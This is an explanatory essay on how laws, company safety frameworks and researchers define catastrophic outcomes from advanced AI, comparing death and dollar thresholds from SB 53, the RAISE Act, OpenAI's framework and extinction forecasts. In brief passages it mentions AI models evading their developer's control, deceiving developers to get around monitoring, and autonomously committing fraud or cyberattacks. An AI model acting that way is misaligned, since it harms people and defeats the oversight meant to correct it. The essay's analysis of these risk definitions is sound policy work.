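# Defining catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI

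## What the word "catastrophic" has to settle

A catastrophic outcome from advanced AI is, roughly, very great harm that results from the use or behaviour of powerful AI systems. "Advanced AI" means systems at or beyond the level of the strongest current ones, including future systems that match or exceed humans at most tasks. Lawmakers, AI companies, forecasters and philosophers all warn of catastrophic outcomes, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some set the threshold at fifty deaths. Others reserve the word for the death of most people, the end of most life on Earth, or the loss of a long and valuable future that humanity could otherwise have had.

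In one imaginary case, a small group uses expert help from an AI system to build and release a new virus. Within two years the virus kills 5% of humanity, about 400 million people. Then a vaccine works, and two generations later population, science and politics are back to about where they would have been without the virus.

The definitions in use disagree on whether the pandemic is a catastrophe, though most people would readily call it one. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets a threshold (the amount of harm at which an outcome starts to count as catastrophic under a law, policy or survey) of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The pandemic's toll is about eight million times that number. The pandemic also meets the standard used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer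 Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes their rule of thumb that 10,000 deaths are too few for a global catastrophe and 10 million are enough.

The same essay quotes a different working definition from the biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif, who describes a global catastrophic risk as something that could permanently alter the course of civilization and undermine its long-term prospects. A pandemic followed by full recovery does not meet this definition, so whether it counts as "global catastrophic" depends on which definition is used.

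*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI dangers, defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Whether the imaginary virus qualifies depends on what "affects" means. If it means "kills", the virus reaches only half the threshold. If it includes everyone who falls ill or loses a parent, the virus probably qualifies. The chapter's examples suggest the looser reading, since they include the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people out of fewer than two billion.

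The strictest definitions include only existential catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction (the death of every human being, with no descendants) or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, meaning the value that the future could still hold. An event that killed four hundred million people would not qualify if humanity later recovered.

### Whose loss, what loss, how much, for how long

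Anyone who writes a definition has to make four choices, whether or not they notice making them.

One question is whose loss counts. In the imaginary pandemic, nearly all the loss falls on people alive at the time. Extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later, and how much those people matter is an open question in ethics. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction naturally comes out as enormously bad if one adds up the welfare of everybody who ever lives. It is less clear what follows on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, tie the badness of an outcome to its being bad for someone in particular. Greaves also notes that some people think humans do so much harm to other animals that an early end to humanity would be an improvement on balance. Hardly anybody drafting AI policy thinks so, but the view shows that the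 choice of whose loss counts can determine whether extinction is judged bad or good.

A definition also needs a unit of harm. Deaths are the obvious unit, and money is the usual second. Bostrom and Ćirković use both. They say that $10 billion of damage is too little for a global catastrophe and that $10 trillion is enough. Dividing each figure by the corresponding death count gives $1 million per death, though nothing in the quoted passage suggests that they meant to put a price on a life.

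Loss of power is harder to count than deaths or lost output. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose for good the power to decide their own future, might involve no deaths. *Venn diagrams* uses the term "desired dystopias" for terrible permanent outcomes that many of the people living through them favour. One example, which the essay takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion. Mortality and output statistics would show nothing unusual in such a world. Grey and Segerie classify AI surveillance that lets authoritarian governments control hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

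A definition must also specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately left the range between 10,000 and 10 million deaths vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. That thousandfold range is acceptable for scholars mapping a field, but too wide for a company that has to know whether a law applies to it.

The last choice is whether the harm has to be irreversible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) relies heavily on this distinction. It puts disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a conventional world war or ten years of rule by a Nazi-like empire, in a different category from irreversible ones. Bostrom called the recoverable disasters extremely horrible and said explicitly that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

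Permanence is an awkward test, though. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observes that on a strict reading, a civilization that was crippled for a billion years and then recovered would not have suffered an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, or at least not what anyone had in mind. The test is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on a forecast. As Greaves notes, people living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last.

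### Severity and likelihood

None of these choices has anything to do with how probable the event is. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Risk is the possibility of a bad outcome, judged by its severity and its likelihood together, and the standard way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability × magnitude

Baum (2009), in a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, starts from this formula and adds that global catastrophic risks are the ones of highest magnitude, whatever their probability. In this usage, "catastrophic" describes only the magnitude. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the 5% pandemic and an accident certain to kill 400,000 people both have an expected toll of 400,000 deaths, but only the pandemic would meet the 10-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe.

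Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use "catastrophe" for the event and "risk" for the chance of it. The first atomic bomb test shows why this distinction helps. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk that was present at the time, even though later knowledge ruled it out, because nobody could then be sure. That knowledge reduced the estimated probability to nothing but did not change how severe a burning atmosphere would be.

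The California law defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the listed harms, so its definition covers likelihood as well as severity. A developer and a regulator could agree that fifty deaths are catastrophic and still go to court over whether the chance was material. Much public argument about whether AI is "a catastrophic risk" probably mixes the two as well, with one side talking about how likely the harm is and the other about how severe it would be.

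### Bostrom's grid

The best-known attempt to put severity in order is a grid. In the 2002 paper Bostrom sorted risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would fare. Three sizes and two intensities gave six boxes. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, enlarged the grid to fifteen. Scope there has five levels:

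- personal: one person
- local: a region or a distinct group
- global: all of humanity or a large part of it
- trans-generational: humanity for many generations
- pan-generational: humanity over all, or almost all, future generations

Severity, previously called intensity, has three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable one is significant but does not completely ruin people's quality of life. A crushing one causes death, or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life.

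Bostrom's grid classifies risks by scope and severity. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, while a stolen car is personal and endurable. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and crushing, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom put an X for existential risk in the top corner, where risks are pan-generational and crushing. He also allowed that the scope axis could extend to "cosmic", where a disaster would destroy the prospects for intelligent life across a region of the universe, and the severity axis to "hellish", for conditions much worse than death.

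The imaginary pandemic is hard to place on the grid because each event gets one severity level, and the pandemic is crushing for the 5% who die and endurable for the 95% who don't. By the 2002 paper's standard it is probably global and endurable, because Bostrom classifies a conventional world war that way, though he grants that such a war could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. This limits the grid's usefulness for AI, because a great many outcomes between a worldwide nuisance and the end of everything fall into the same category, including most of those that laws address.

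*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) calls the 2008 book's definition of existential risk tautological. The book defined an existential risk as "transgenerational" in scope and "terminal" in intensity. A transgenerational event affected all generations that could ever exist, and a terminal event caused death or "permanently and drastically" reduced quality of life. Both the scope and the intensity criteria therefore include permanence.

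Calling the definition circular is a little strong. Using "permanent" twice is redundant, but one can tell whether an event affects all future generations without first deciding whether it is existential. Bostrom could also fairly reply that "permanent" means something different on each axis. His 2002 examples of a terminal outcome for one person include severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison, which are permanent for that person but last no longer than a lifetime. On that reading, severity measures how much of each life the event ruins, and scope measures how many lives it affects. The 2012 wording still has permanence on both axes, so the complaint and the reply both apply to it.

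Another, more damaging objection from Torres is that Bostrom put sizes in space (personal, local and global) on the same axis as a size in time (transgenerational), as if they were alternatives. That leaves no category for a survivable mutation in the germ line (the cells that pass on genes), which starts with one person and can pass down a single family indefinitely. It also leaves none for a regime that used AI to hold one country for ever and left the rest of the world alone. Torres proposes asking both how many people an event affects at a given moment and how many it affects over time. This also gives a natural place to ageing, which kills everyone everywhere without ending the species.

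### From fifty deaths to all life

A simple ladder is more useful than a grid for the definitions that count deaths. The figures below round the world's population to 8 billion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Where the line falls | Human deaths | Step up from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 (serious injuries also count) | – |
| Global catastrophe, after Bostrom and Ćirković | about 10 million | × 200,000 (5.3 orders of magnitude) |
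| A tenth of humanity | 800 million | × 80 (1.9 orders) |
| Most of humanity | more than 4 billion | × 5 (0.7 orders) |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | × 2 (0.3 orders) |
| Most or all life on Earth | up to 8 billion, plus other species | none in human deaths |

The human toll grows about 160 million times from the lowest threshold to the highest. That is a little over eight orders of magnitude, and well over half of them lie between the California law and the 10-million threshold. The 5% pandemic sits between 10 million deaths and a tenth of humanity. The upper thresholds look close together only because the table counts casualties. Someone who cares about future generations will think the step from "most" to "all" is the largest.

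The loss of natural life, meaning the destruction of most or all living things and ecosystems, is a separate threshold only for people who give weight to other species. Some AI scenarios would reach it. In one from Bostrom's 2002 paper, a superintelligent machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. The loss of humanity's potential doesn't fit on a scale of deaths, because it can happen with any number of deaths, including none.

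The threshold for "catastrophic" affects which harms a law covers and how readers should interpret a survey result. SB 53 counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident, so it doesn't cover a slow slide into dependence on AI through millions of ordinary decisions, however far it goes. If forecasters put the chance of an "AI catastrophe" this century at 10% (an invented figure), that would be far more alarming if the question was about extinction than if it was about fifty deaths.

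The definition also affects which risks people look for. A developer working to the California definition will test its models for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for escape from human control, since those are the incidents the law lists. Grey and Segerie also worry about power gathering in a few hands and about present-day values becoming impossible to revise. Either could happen without an incident, so a safety team that looks only for incidents could miss both.

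## Thresholds of deaths and dollars in laws and company policies

Lawmakers have good reasons to define catastrophe by incidents and casualties. A coroner can count fifty deaths and an insurer can estimate the cost of a burnt-out power station, but nobody has a comparable procedure for measuring humanity's lost potential, and a judge would probably not want to invent one. A law that applied only to human extinction could never be enforced, because nobody would be left to enforce it. If the threshold were 800 million deaths, enforcement would come too late to be of much use.

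A low threshold also makes developers check for dangerous abilities early. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent. The model's ability is the same whether the attack kills sixty people or six thousand. The death toll depends on the ventilation, the weather and the attacker's competence, which the developer can't know when testing the model. A legal threshold of six thousand deaths might mainly give the developer an excuse not to check. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted the need to act early even as he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, writing, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his veto message at length.

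A casualty count also doesn't require any view about the far future. People who disagree about whether unborn generations matter as much as living ones, or matter at all, can agree that 51 deaths from nerve gas are worth preventing. They can pass a law together without first settling long-running disputes in population ethics.

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties is less exact in practice than it looks. The law regulates risk, so a developer applying the threshold before release has to forecast casualties, and no forecast of a cyberattack's toll is precise enough to distinguish 45 deaths from 55. The exact number matters only after an incident, when somebody has to decide whether it qualified.

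### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. In the text AGORA reproduces, the law covers harm to which a company would "materially contribute" through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The word "storage" extends the law to models stolen before release. "Materially contribute" means the model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. For example, a developer would not be exempt just because a terrorist who used its model also had a chemistry degree and a rented laboratory.

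The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage or loss. Serious injuries count exactly as much as deaths, so an attack that left 51 people paralysed and killed nobody would qualify. Either way the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
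- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law's definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). If other foundation models counted as sources, each company could excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors'. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

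The statute defines "property" as "tangible or intangible property", which includes company shares. On that definition alone, a fall in share prices could count as a catastrophe. Section 22757.16 prevents this by providing that a drop in the value of "equity does not count as damage to or loss of property". The part of the act that protects whistleblowers repeats the exclusion. New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026), the codified section of that state's law, contains the same exclusion, differing only in using "shall not count" for "does not count" and "article" for "chapter".

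Excluding falls in share prices greatly affects which events count as catastrophic. In January 2025 Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. That is almost 600 times California's dollar threshold, and nobody was hurt. If share prices counted, a cyberattack that briefly frightened investors could qualify as catastrophic solely because of the fall in the market.

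It is less clear whether other financial losses count as "loss of property". If a cyberattack closes a port for a week, the port's customers lose a great deal of trade, but the attack may not damage or take anything that belongs to them. A court would probably have to decide whether lost trade counts.

SB 53 attaches fairly light duties to these thresholds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or failing to follow their own framework. A developer that met these requirements would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model helped to kill a thousand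 people, although victims could still sue under other laws.

The threshold of fifty casualties determines which risks a company has to plan for, but some reporting duties start well below it. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and a loss of control that injures one person qualifies. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also qualifies, even if no one is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the manner of the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

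### Where the figures came from

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, went through several definitions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early 2024 version was based on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". The threshold for weapons of mass destruction was "mass casualties". For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by an autonomous model, the only threshold was $500 million of damage. By June 2024, casualties had been added to the definition for those two categories, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

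The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, called its threshold "critical harm". It kept the phrase "mass casualties" but gave no number for it. It covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack as well as one that carried out the attack, and it counted a series of attacks together. A final category covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". The bill would also have raised its dollar figures with inflation every year. In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for singling out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

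SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number. The same Assembly committee's *SB 53* analysis of July 2025 describes a draft with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the dangerous capabilities included helping someone else with a cyberattack. By September, the bill no longer included "scheme, or course of conduct" or helping human hackers, and the casualty threshold had fallen from 100 to 50.

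The committee's September briefing lists how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including the equity exclusion and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not mention that they also lowered the casualty figure, which broadened the bill. Part of the explanation may be that industry can more easily accept a lower figure when crossing it has fewer consequences.

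The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property, and did not exclude losses in equity value. It banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

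On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed the amendments she had asked for. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains California's definition almost word for word, including the three kinds of model behaviour and the exclusions. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amendments also removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

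New York lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 51 and changed the term from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk". The legislators were copying California rather than making a point about language. As a result, two large states now use the gravest term available for the lowest casualty figure either had considered.

### Company policies and the European rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets much higher thresholds than California does. It covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the casualty threshold is 40 times California's and the dollar threshold 200 times. OpenAI explains that a high threshold ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and adds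 that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. This is a sensible argument against low thresholds, because people working to prevent the largest disasters should not spend their time on much smaller incidents.

OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is broader than California's "property", and its definition makes no exception for falls in share prices. Read literally, it would include Nvidia's one-day loss of market value in 2025, which was large enough to meet the threshold. Presumably nobody at OpenAI would read it that way, but California's law explicitly excludes such losses.

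In practice, OpenAI applies its framework by testing capabilities rather than estimating casualties. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can check for that ability without estimating how large a disaster it could cause. OpenAI uses the test result to decide which safeguards apply, and the figure in the definition to explain why the ability matters. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the figure may change.

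OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that this document explains how the company's practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" in its definition of systemic risk, which combines California's legal wording with the company's own term. California's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, so the company must plan for a risk of 200 deaths even though that is far short of OpenAI's "thousands".

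Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe, close to the figures OpenAI later adopted. Google DeepMind based the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Meta's February 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological and chemical weapons to people with modest skills, and described them in words rather than numbers. These descriptions may be harder to game than a numerical threshold, but they are also harder for outsiders to check.

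The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets numerical thresholds for models rather than for deaths. It defines systemic risk as a model's large effect on the EU market, or as harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The act treats a model as posing systemic risk by default if its training took 10^25 operations, according to the California working group on frontier AI, which the Assembly committee quotes. Regulators may also consider other measures, such as whether the model has 10,000 registered business users.

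The EU's approach is easy to apply at the start because a developer knows how much computing power it has used. It also covers harms that California leaves out, including damage to rights and to society that causes no deaths. But the EU's definition gives little help in deciding how bad such damage has to be, so a company can know that the rules apply to its model without knowing which outcomes are severe enough to plan for.

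### Twenty million dollars a casualty

Thresholds that pair deaths with dollars invite an obvious calculation:

implied rate = dollar threshold ÷ casualty threshold

Dividing SB 53's damage threshold of $1 billion by its threshold of 50 casualties gives $20 million per casualty. The same calculation gives $1 million per death for Bostrom and Ćirković's figures for a global catastrophe, and $100,000 per death for one expert survey, which set its threshold at one million deaths or $100 billion.

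| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Dollars per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (2024) | "mass casualties" | $500 million | no figure possible |
| SB 53 draft (July 2025) | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
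| OpenAI's "severe harm" | thousands | hundreds of billions | very roughly $100 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper figures | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Expert survey | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The two thresholds in each row are alternatives joined by "or", and the definitions contain no rule for trading one against the other, so the figures in the last column are not prices for a human life. For example, an AI-run cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither of SB 53's thresholds. If the law valued each casualty at $20 million, the 40 deaths would add $800 million, and the attack would qualify with a total of $1.7 billion.

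The history of SB 53 also suggests that the implied rate of dollars per casualty is not a price on life. Legislators doubled that rate when they cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50 and left the dollar figure unchanged, but they had not decided that a life was worth twice as much. The law also treats a serious injury and a death alike, so the rate would be a strange price for a life even if someone had intended one.

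The survey's rate and OpenAI's differ by a factor of about a thousand, which is hard to explain if the drafters all started from a shared scale of severity and converted it into deaths and dollars. More likely, they picked round numbers for each. If so, the death and dollar thresholds are separate judgements, and a definition can set a high threshold for one and a low threshold for the other.

The rate also indicates which threshold an event is likely to cross first. Under SB 53, an attack on people will usually cross the casualty threshold first, and an attack on computers or buildings will usually cross the dollar threshold first. At the survey's rate of $100,000 a death, an event should nearly always cross the dollar threshold first. To cross the death threshold first, a disaster would have to kill a million people while doing less than $100 billion of damage, which is difficult to imagine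 in any rich country. A forecaster answering the survey is therefore mostly estimating the chance of a very expensive event, and a reader who remembers only the million deaths will mistake the answer for the chance of something much deadlier. This is a flaw in how the survey pairs its numbers, and it is not enough to support the broader charge that money has displaced lives in how people think about AI.

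Inflation also lowers SB 53's dollar threshold in real terms, because the law has no equivalent of SB 1047's annual adjustment. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so the financial threshold will have fallen by about a quarter, while the casualty threshold will not have changed.

### Too low, too sudden, too specific

The most common complaint about California's threshold is that fifty deaths are not a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, since a full airliner carries more people than that. Losses of $1 billion are also common. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather disasters in the United States in 2024 that each cost at least that much. If several hailstorms a year reach the threshold, it seems odd to call both them and the end of civilization catastrophic.

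Defenders of the law can answer that "catastrophic risk" is a technical term in SB 53, used to separate the risks that large companies must write down from those they may ignore. For that purpose, some unnecessary paperwork is better than mistakenly omitting a risk, which could lead to deaths. They can also argue that a low threshold does not force anyone to treat all risks alike, because the legislature's findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" and the law allows companies to set several tiers of capability thresholds.

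This seems right about the law's duties but not about its use of the word "catastrophic". The duties in SB 53 would work just as well under New York's old term, "critical harm". Under the current term, a company can publish a summary of its "catastrophic risk" assessment without making clear whether it has considered 60 deaths, 60 million or both. The statute doesn't require companies to separate the two, and readers who care about the difference would be better served if it did.

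The single-incident wording is a more serious weakness. Suppose an AI system defrauds 300,000 people of $5,000 each over six months, with nobody supervising it. The losses total $1.5 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the law's list. The July draft plainly covered this as a "scheme", but under the final text the developer's lawyers will argue that there were 300,000 incidents, each costing $5,000.

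Still, some limit on adding harms together is necessary. If a product has a billion users and contributes to the death of one in every ten million, it contributes to a hundred deaths. Without a requirement that the deaths be connected, almost any popular technology would count as catastrophic, including cars. Tying the harm to one incident also gives investigators a chain of causes to follow. But the earlier draft's wording, "scheme, or course of conduct", would have required the harms to be connected and still covered the fraud, so it looks better than the law on this point.

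Neither wording covers a gradual increase in dependence on AI, though the European definition is broad enough to include much of that, at least on paper.

The list of causes also has gaps. The cyberattack clause requires an absence of meaningful human oversight, so it probably doesn't cover a criminal gang that directs a model at every step to black out a hospital network. SB 1047 would have covered this attack if the model gave the gang precise instructions, and the July draft of SB 53 would have covered it if the model helped in any way.

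Accidents are another gap. If a model running a chemical plant set a valve incorrectly and 200 people died, it would not have built a weapon, attacked a computer or evaded anyone's control. A human operator who made the same mistake would more likely be charged with manslaughter than murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered more of these cases because they included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

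A closed list can still be defended because it tells a company in advance what to test for, which Hochul found roughly lacking in the first RAISE Act. SB 1047's category of harms of "comparable severity" would have filled most of the gaps, but companies would have had to guess what a court would find comparable. The Assembly committee also gives a principled reason for the items on the list. The working group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee believes that each of the listed behaviours once required expert knowledge that a frontier model can now supply.

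That reasoning depends on what models can do, which changes quickly, so the list will need revising. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and advise on which companies the law should cover. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York allows a broader review, because the office that administers the amended RAISE Act must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act, including the threshold of fifty deaths.

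## The death of most or all humans as the measure

The thresholds in laws and company policies range from about fifty casualties to thousands. Researchers who study global catastrophes start at ten million deaths, and some count only the death of the whole species. Researchers and lawmakers both count deaths, partly because deaths are easy to recognise and counting them requires no view about the far future.

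In *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) chose not to build on the usual definition of existential risk, which refers to humanity's long-term potential. They call that definition "deeply ambiguous" because applying it requires specifying what humanity should value in the long run. Researchers can work out how a disaster might kill billions without answering that question.

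Fixing the death toll also makes different threats, such as an asteroid and a hostile AI system, comparable. If researchers consider only whether each threat would kill everyone, severity is constant and they need to estimate only likelihood, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on how researchers estimate such dangers. In practice, some studies estimate the chance of extinction and others the chance of something milder, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

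Nearly every moral view condemns killing billions of people, but there is less agreement about human extinction as such. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes.

Counting deaths is also close to how most people judge disasters when unprompted. Schubert and his co-authors described three outcomes to a British sample: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. They asked which step was worse, from nobody to 80% or from 80% to everybody. Of the 213 people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% chose the second step. The share rose to 47% in a version where the catastrophe made people infertile but killed no one. When the study was repeated in the United States, the rise was smaller, from 19% to 29%, and could have been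 chance. The researchers concluded that people focus on the victims, though reminding the British participants of the long-term consequences also raised the share, to 50%.

The definition of catastrophe matters for public warnings about AI. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that called mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Most readers presumably took this to mean everyone dying, and would have been surprised to learn that a signatory meant a future in which people survive but have the wrong values.

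### From ten million deaths to the last five thousand people

Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure of 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion of damage, is the lowest of the thresholds in common use. Ten million deaths would be one person in 800. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) collects estimates that put the death tolls of both world wars and the 1918 influenza well above that number. Covid-19 also exceeded it, if the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 is right.

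The death of a tenth of humanity is a much higher bar. The Global Challenges Foundation uses it (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). The Forecasting Research Institute also used it in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, but required the deaths to occur within a five-year period. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the rule in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

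It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify. Neither world war killed more than about 4% of humanity. Beckstead estimates that the Black Death killed 17–45% of the world's population between 1346 and 1350, which would qualify. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay about the forecasting contest, puts the toll at about 20% over a few decades, which might be too slow to qualify.

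Kemp and his co-authors call a loss of 10% of the global population "global decimation" and reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25%. Both terms also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They chose 10% because a loss of that size has a precedent, and 25% because they considered a loss of that size unprecedented. If Beckstead's higher figures for the Black Death are right, a 25% loss has a precedent too. The choice of thresholds doesn't depend on this, since Kemp and his co-authors describe the percentages as partly arbitrary rules of thumb.

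In a later project on AI, the forecasting institute grouped human extinction with any AI-caused population fall of at least 50% that came with a large drop in wellbeing. Forecasters at the institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, a threshold that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) set out in *Conditional Trees* for a study of AI risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is stricter still and examines what could kill everyone.

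| Threshold | Who uses it | Deaths, out of 8 billion | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths (or $10 trillion) | Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | 7.99 billion |
| 10% dead within five years | 2022 forecasting tournament | 800 million | 7.2 billion |
| 25% dead, with critical systems disrupted | Kemp and colleagues | 2 billion | 6 billion |
| Population down 50%, with a large drop in wellbeing | later forecasting project on AI | 4 billion | 4 billion |
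| Fewer than 5,000 people left | McCaslin and colleagues | almost 8 billion | under 5,000 |
| Nobody left | ÓhÉigeartaigh | 8 billion | 0 |

The last column shows why the top of the scale is so contentious. Between the 10% threshold and the 5,000-survivor threshold, deaths increase only tenfold, while survivors decrease by a factor of more than a million.

Time limits also cause problems. If an AI-run war killed 140 million people a year for ten years, 1.4 billion people would die, but (leaving births aside) the deaths in any five-year period would stay below 10% of the population. A longer window would include this war but make it harder to say that the deaths belonged to one event.

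A threshold based on the share of the world's population killed can also miss the near-total destruction of a people. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Because the deaths were spread over generations, they would probably not meet the tournament's test for a catastrophe. Some critics of extinction research similarly argue that concern for humanity as a whole draws attention away from disasters already happening to marginalised groups.

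### Why forecasters stop at 5,000

McCaslin and her co-authors count AI as having caused extinction if the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100 and AI is a proximate cause. Read literally, this definition includes outcomes in which as many as 4,999 people are still alive.

A threshold of zero survivors would be worse. If a single submarine crew survived, the outcome would not meet the threshold, even if the crew had no realistic chance of rebuilding the population. Nobody could search every island and bunker for survivors, and if there were none, nobody would be alive to record that.

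There is also a biological reason to set the threshold at a small number of survivors rather than zero. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed for enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A group of that size could still starve or die in an epidemic. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. If she is about right, humanity would probably go extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

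A tiny founding population need not die out for genetic reasons. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The comparison is optimistic, though, because those 350 people had neighbours, markets and functioning farms around them.

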